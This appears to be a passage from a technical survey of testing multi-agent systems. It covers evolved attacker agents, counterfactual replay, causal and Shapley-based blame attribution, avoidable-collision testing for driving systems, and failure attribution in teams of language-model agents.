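In Special 3, the tested team scored 8 points without any help, so a lack of help from the attackers does not explain why it scored 1 when they were present. Kidney and Denzinger watched these runs and found that when an attacker came near, the tested agents stopped trying to dig out survivors they could have freed on their own. After a while they did nothing, though they still had time and energy. Something similar happened in Special 1. The random worlds had too many survivors for two attackers to block them all.

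The attackers were much simpler than the agents they tested, because they needed to produce only one failure in one world. This makes them easy to evolve. But their actions are fixed, like those of recorded traffic, so they are hard to reuse, and the tester has to run the search again after any change to the tested agents.

The same research group later tested policies for patrol boats that intercept intruders in a harbour. *Creating and Evaluating Goal Ordering Structures* (2010) describes how these searches rank several measures of success by priority. For example, a tester might rank reaching the target first and the distance from the nearest patrol boat second. Where a tester places a new measure in this order can greatly change what the search finds, so two testers with the same simulator and measures may find different weaknesses.

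### Looking for a failure nobody has described

These searches need a measure of how close a run comes to the unwanted behaviour. Denzinger describes calculating this measure after every interaction with the attackers and adding up the results, which lets the search improve before it has found a complete failure. But someone has to describe the behaviour first, and the most troublesome emergent failures may be ones nobody has thought of.

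A broad measure reduces this problem. Kidney and Denzinger searched for low scores rather than inactive robots, and discovered the inactivity when they watched the runs. In *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences* (2009), Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues guided their search by the difference between the system's solution and the best possible one. This can reveal any kind of waste, including the chase for coins, but the tester has to be able to work out the best solution.

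Terry (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Systems for Evaluation and Applications to Complex Systems*, looked for behaviours without describing any in advance. For each of 12 environments, Terry selected the 16 best-performing sets of training settings and trained ten teams with each. Teams that earned enough reward went on to human review, with five recorded runs per team and up to 800 per environment. Terry lists 86 behaviours in total in a table, but claims over a hundred in the abstract. Twenty-two were in one version of Pistonball, where a row of pistons rolls a ball across the screen.

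The search also found previously unknown bugs in most of the environments. In environments with more than two behaviours, repeating the training with a single set of settings almost never produced all of them, so a developer who always uses the same settings may know only a few of the ways a team can behave. However, the method discards teams with low rewards, so it can reveal a team that scores well by unwanted means but would miss the two agents stuck in a doorway. It also shows what other training runs might produce, not what one finished team will do in a new situation.

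Watching hundreds of recordings is slow, and two reviewers may group behaviours differently. An anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal runs look like and flags the rest, could select the recordings worth watching. Altmann and colleagues suggest that such a detector could have revealed other agents that were absent during training. In their grids, though, the agents observe only familiar positions and targets, so the detector would have to detect that an agent's moves no longer change its position, or receive information that the agents lack.

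An anomaly detector would also miss a failure that was common in its training data. If it was trained on orchard runs between episodes 900 and 1,500, it would classify an orchard stripped by the halfway point as normal. A detector trained on data from colluding sellers would do the same with steady high prices. A person watching the orchard would notice the bare ground at once, but a person watching the prices would need to know the competitive price to see that they were too high.

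### Is "emergent" another word for "unspecified"?

One could object that these failures seem mysterious only because nobody wrote down the requirement. "Both agents reach their targets within 30 steps" is an easy test to write, and Altmann's agents fail it every time they meet in the doorway. Similar requirements would cover the orchard and the petrol market. On this view, calling a failure emergent just excuses developers for not testing the whole system.

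As the objection says, many emergent failures are easy to detect once someone has written a requirement for the system and run the agents together. But the written requirement does not help isolated tests detect them. In the crossroads example, even if the developers had banned deadlock from the start, the cars would still have passed every test with three or fewer cars.

Developers also can't work out what to require of each agent from a requirement for the system alone. Many rules would work at the crossroads, such as always letting the car from the north go first, but only if all four cars follow the same one. Pricing is harder, because a rule against responding to a rival's price cut by cutting prices would stop sellers from punishing each other but would also ban ordinary competition.

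Whether a failure counts as emergent also depends on which isolated tests the developer has run. If the developer tests each car with three stand-ins that also give way to the right, the deadlock appears in an isolated test and no longer counts as emergent. A report of an emergent failure should therefore list the isolated tests that the agents passed and the stand-ins used in them.

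## Finding which agent caused a failure

When a single agent fails a test, the fault lies in its policy, the environment or the specification. If a spacecraft crashes, the policy may have fired the wrong thruster, the simulator may have miscalculated the descent, or the reward may have favoured speed over a soft landing. Once the developers rule out the environment and the specification, they know which policy to retrain because there is only one.

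With several agents, the same process of elimination leaves several policies as possible causes. One agent may be at fault, as when a robot steers into the door frame. The fault may lie in a pair, as when A's robot 1 and B's robot 2 collide at the doorway although each does well with its own partner. Or no single agent may be at fault, as with the delay that the new road caused. A tester can therefore know that a team failed without knowing which policy to change. RTCA searches for the agents whose mistakes would hurt a team most, but those may not be the agents that caused a particular failure.

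### Replaying a run with one change

The basic tool is counterfactual replay, which reruns a failed test with one action changed:

1. Start from the same state and seed, and repeat the recorded actions up to the step in question.
2. Give one agent a different action at that step.
3. Let the run continue with the same chance events, and compare the outcomes.

If the changed run passes, the original action was a but-for cause, meaning the failure would not have happened without it. Suppose both robots tried to go through the doorway at the same time and lost 10 points. Changing either robot's action to Wait raises the score from −10 to +4. Both actions are but-for causes, so replay doesn't rule out either robot as a cause.

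Reusing the seed does not always reproduce the same chance events. If the simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, a changed action can use up an extra number, so every later event gets a different one. Testers can prevent this by giving each source of chance its own sequence.

The answer can also depend on how the simulator turns random numbers into events. Suppose a robot slips half the time on either of two ramps, and in the recorded run it took the left ramp and slipped. With the same random number, it would also have slipped on the right ramp if low numbers cause slips on both ramps, but not if low numbers cause slips on the left and high numbers cause them on the right. Both versions of the simulator have the same probabilities, so we can't tell from ordinary runs which is correct.

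To deal with this, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) assume in *Agent-Specific Effects* that the possible results of each event have a fixed order and that a higher random number never produces a lower result. They tested the assumption in a task where six agents moved through a graph and the true model was known, and found that assuming a wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

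### Recorded or reacting co-players

In a longer episode, changing one agent's action can affect what its co-players do next, so the tester has to choose between keeping the co-players' recorded actions and letting their policies react. Suppose robot 2 sees robot 1's choice at the doorway and copies it. Robot 1 went, robot 2 followed, and they collided. The table shows what happens if the tester changes robot 1's action to Wait, and what happens if only robot 2 behaves as though robot 1 had waited.

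| Change | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Score | Difference from −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits, robot 2 keeps its recorded action | waits | goes | +4 | +14 |
| Robot 1 waits, robot 2 reacts | waits | waits | 0 | +10 |
| Only robot 2 responds to the change | goes | waits | +4 | +14 |

By replaying robot 2's recorded actions, the tester learns that waiting was the better choice for robot 1 given what robot 2 did. To learn what would have happened if robot 1 had waited, the tester has to let robot 2 react. A developer considering retraining robot 1 usually needs this second test, because the real robot 2 will react too.

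Whether an agent counts as a cause can depend on whether the analysis holds the other agents' actions fixed or lets them react. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in either a victim's water or his wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. In the recorded run, the bodyguard put the antidote in the water, the assassin poisoned the wine, and the victim died. If the assassin's action stays fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard appears to have caused the death. If the assassin can react, the victim dies whichever drink gets the antidote.

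The +14 in the last row of the doorway table is an agent-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents. It can't simply be added to the +14 for recorded actions, because the sum would be 28 and the full effect is only 10. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does give the right total:

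full effect = effect through the agents − reverse state effect

To find the reverse state effect, the tester keeps the agents' reactions and restores robot 1's original action. This raises the score from 0 to +4, so the full effect is 14 − 4 = 10.

Both papers apply these ideas to a simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, which a simulated clinician can override. In one failed case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. About 37 of those percentage points came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 45 came from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action if the clinician could not have foreseen the AI's reactions.

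Such indirect effects were common in the 2023 experiments. Triantafyllou and colleagues selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly highly (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician. A tester who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI's alternative treatment was better for the patient, when it helped mainly by leading the clinician to act differently.

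The 2024 paper divides an effect among several reacting agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory described below. In one experiment, a language model instructed two robots delivering coloured objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model told that robot to deliver the object to a different place. The method assigned the whole agent-mediated effect to the robot and none to the language model, because only the robot could change the environment directly. A developer who wanted to know whose instructions mattered would need a different measure.

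### When one change is not enough

Some failures could not have been prevented by changing any single action. If two robots block a corridor and both have to back up to clear it, changing only one robot's action leaves the corridor blocked. The tester then has to look for a minimal set of actions, where changing all of them would prevent the failure but changing only some of them would not.

A minimal set can include actions that were not mistakes. In another example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity and does nothing at the second, because the assassin's policy is to use the second opportunity only if the water is not yet poisoned. Preventing the death requires changing both actions, so the but-for test lists "did not poison the water the second time" as part of the cause.

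A well-known definition by Halpern and Pearl avoids this by letting the tester hold some actions at their recorded values. But in the bodyguard example, the tester can then hold the assassin's action fixed, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when it took it. Any other action that has to change is a condition for preventing the failure. They also require the cause and its conditions together to be minimal, so the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause because the assassin's action is enough by itself.

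They compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes of different values. Two agents with fixed rules played against two opponents, and the researchers looked for the causes of games that the agents failed to win. In one five-round game, all four players bid a card equal to the prize in every round, and the game ended 0–0. Even this simple game had 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and condition. One cause was the first agent's opening bid of 5. If it had bid 1 and then followed its usual rules, its team would have won by a point.

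Judged by the paper's criterion, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually misclassified at least two bids in games where the two agents made 12 bids between them, and the but-for test usually misclassified at least three. When these errors were corrected, the largest total change in the agents' responsibility scores in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Typical changes may be much smaller.

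In the 0–0 game, the causes stayed the same, but most of the responsibility shifted from one agent to the other as the researchers included more information about the alternatives and conditions in the scoring. The researchers also had advantages that a tester may lack. They knew every policy and chance event, and they could search all combinations of up to four actions.

### Sharing the loss at the doorway

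When several agents contribute to a failure, developers may want a number for each agent's share. The Shapley value calculates one by comparing the run with a reference behaviour, which is how the agents should have acted. Let v(S) be the team's score when the agents in group S act as they did in the run and all the others follow the reference behaviour. With n agents, the share of agent i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S without agent i

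The tester starts with every agent following the reference behaviour, then switches them to their actual behaviour one at a time. An agent's share of the total change in score is the average change when it switches, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose both robots went, and the reference behaviour is that both wait. Starting from the reference, switching robot 1 to going raises the score from 0 to +4, and then switching robot 2 lowers it to −10. Robot 1's change is +4 and robot 2's is −14. If robot 2 is switched first, the two values swap, so each robot's average change is (4 − 14) / 2 = −5.

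If the reference is team A's convention, in which robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, robot 1 did what it should. Whichever robot is switched first, switching robot 1 doesn't change the score, while switching robot 2 lowers it from +4 to −10.

| Reference behaviour | Reference score | Robot 1's share | Robot 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Team A: robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | +4 | 0 | −14 |
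| Team B: robot 2 goes, robot 1 waits | +4 | −14 | 0 |

The actions and the score are the same in every row, so which agent is to blame depends on the norm the tester chose. The tester can't get that norm from more replays and has to take it from outside the run, for instance from a right-of-way rule or an agreement between suppliers.

Even when one agent is clearly at fault under a norm, retraining that agent may not be the best repair. In the earlier example, a developer replaced team A with team B but updated robot 2 a day too early. Team A's convention was still in force, so robot 2's share is the whole −14. But robot 2's new policy is the one the developer wanted, so the developer should fix the update procedure instead of retraining the robot.

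### Requirements that conflict

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compare the team's expected return with the best that any joint policy could earn. For each group of agents, they calculate how much the team could gain if that group switched to its best policies while everyone else stayed the same. They then apply the Shapley value to these gains to divide the blame among individual agents.

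When both robots always go, the team falls 14 points short of the best possible score of +4. Either robot could recover all 14 points by waiting, so each gets a blame score of 7. This method treats the robots equally without specifying which one should have waited, but it also doesn't account for any convention they had agreed on.

The 2021 paper lists several properties that a method for assigning blame should have. Four of them can't all hold at once:

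- Efficiency: the agents' blame scores add up to the team's whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal scores.
- Invariance: an agent that can't improve the result of any group gets zero.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's score does not rise when it adopts a policy that is at least as good for the team, while the others keep theirs.

The Shapley value has the first three properties but not performance monotonicity, as the doorway example shows. Suppose robot 2 goes with probability 0.2. If robot 1 always waits, the pair earns 0.8 on average. If robot 1 also goes with probability 0.2, the pair earns 0.88, but robot 1's blame score rises from 0.2 to 1.56. When robot 1 always waits, robot 2 could raise the pair's average to 4 by always going, so robot 2 gets most of the blame. When robot 1 sometimes goes, the highest average robot 2 could achieve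 by changing only its own behavior is 1.2, so robot 1 gets more of the blame. Rewarding robots for low blame scores would therefore discourage this improvement.

A simpler method, marginal contribution, scores each agent by how much that agent alone could improve the result. When Robot 1 improves, its score correctly falls from 0.4 to 0.32. But the two robots' scores add up to only 0.64, although the pair is 3.12 points short of the maximum. When both robots always go, the total is too high instead, because each robot scores 14 and the sum of 28 is twice the shortfall.

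Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It divides each group's possible gain equally among the members that can affect it, then averages the results over all groups. The method satisfies weaker versions of efficiency and performance monotonicity.

The methods were compared in a task where four agents always choose the upper path, but the team is rewarded only if at least m of them choose the lower one. The table shows how much of the shortfall each method assigns in total, calculated from that method's formula. The Banzhaf index is similar to the Shapley value but gives every group of agents the same weight.

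| Agents that must change (m) | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 150% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 150% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

When a failure can be fixed only by changing two or more agents together, marginal contribution attributes none of it to any agent. The Shapley value always divides the whole shortfall among the agents, so it is better for explaining a coordination failure.

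The results favour other methods for rewarding or penalising agents. In a second task, one agent moved through a grid, and a supervising agent could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The supervisor planned with a model of the first agent, so its policy was best when that model was accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the supervisor its lowest blame score when the model was accurate, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

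These methods need the agents' policies, which testers may have to estimate from recorded runs. In the experiments, applying the Shapley value directly to estimated policies typically blamed an agent too much. A cautious version that takes the lowest score consistent with the data never did this, but it left more of the shortfall unexplained. The work also grows quickly with the number of agents, because each group of agents needs its own best policies and ten agents form 1,023 groups.

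### Avoidable collisions

Researchers who test driving systems often look for collisions that the tested car could have avoided. The previous solvability methods check whether some policy could have passed a test. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) applies a narrower check by looking for another configuration of the same driving system that avoids the crash.

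A sequential search for avoidable collisions first finds a collision, then looks for a configuration that avoids it. A combined search looks for both together. In a comparison, the combined search found more avoidable collisions, even in cases where the sequential search found none, because a search for collisions alone may converge on crashes too severe for any configuration to avoid.

Wang et al. (2023) also pair each collision by the tested vehicle with a collision-free remedy. Their testbench, A2CoST, searches for both using a logic solver. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) define formal conditions that separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. They argue that existing studies often generate crashes without a principled way to tell the difference.

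Under the avoidability criterion, the tested car is cleared if nothing it could have done would have prevented the crash. If both the tested car and another driver could have prevented it, the criterion doesn't settle who is to blame. This is the case at the doorway, where either robot could have avoided the collision. Traffic law often resolves such cases by giving one driver priority, which for the robots would mean choosing team A's or team B's convention.

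DoppelTest, a 2023 method for testing driving systems, runs the system under test in every simulated vehicle, so a badly scripted car can't cause a traffic violation. The developer can attribute a violation to the system without deciding which copy caused it, as long as the vehicles could have avoided it from their starting positions. For instance, if two copies of an "always go" policy meet at the doorway, the policy is at fault regardless of which copy should have waited.

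Every car runs the same system, so this is a form of self-play and can miss failures that occur with other drivers. Testing with other drivers can reveal those failures, but then the developer again has to decide which side was at fault.

### Teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents leave written records that another language model can read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) presents three ways to use a model as a judge that names the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred:

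- All at once: the judge reads the task and the complete log.
- Step by step: the judge checks each step in order and stops when it finds a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half.

For a log of 64 steps, judging the whole log at once takes one judgement, going step by step takes up to 64, and repeatedly halving the log takes about six. The step-by-step judge may stop too soon, because an early mistake may not be decisive if the team later corrects it.

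In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges do on programs written by MetaGPT, a system in which language-model agents share the work of software development. They identified the causes of 100 failures by hand. In 83 cases, an agent had produced a flawed intermediate result, such as a bad design. Correcting that result and rerunning the system fixed 78 of the 83, which is strong evidence that most of the human diagnoses were useful.

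Language models did much worse on the same kind of task. Given all the intermediate results and the incorrect program, GPT-4o identified the cause in 41 of 100 failures, Qwen-2.5-Coder in 37 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in 34. All three models date from 2024, so current models may do better. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the three models often chose results that tend to accompany failures but did not cause them.

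CAM replaces the judge's opinion with experiments. It divides the agents' intermediate results into features, introduces realistic errors into those features and measures whether the final program still works. Suppose a user asks for a stable sorting program, one that keeps equal items in their original order, and the design specifies quicksort, which is not stable. Replacing the design fixes the program, while correcting only the implementation steps may not. CAM's ranking of the features agreed closely with manual analysis (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91). Improving the three features it ranked highest repaired 73.6% of failures.

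Some features mattered mainly in combination. In 78.8% of cases, an error in the choice of programming language affected the result only when the researchers also changed another feature. Checking each feature separately would miss such failures, just as checking each robot separately misses the collision at the doorway. CAM ranks features instead of agents, so a developer still has to work out whether to change the agent that wrote a flawed result or the agent that gave it poor instructions.

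Experiments of this kind suit learned policies better than judges do. Policies that coordinate through movement leave only observations and actions, so a judge has no written reasoning to read. Testers can replay their episodes with little computation in a fast simulator, whereas one run of a code-writing team can use around 10,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads or writes).

Testers can often find a norm for judging language-model agents more easily, because developers give these agents roles in words. If a designer agent's instructions require a stable sorting method and it chooses quicksort, which is usually not stable, the tester can check the choice against the instructions. Robots that learned from a shared reward have no written roles. To determine which robot was wrong to go through a doorway, a developer has to write down who should go first.
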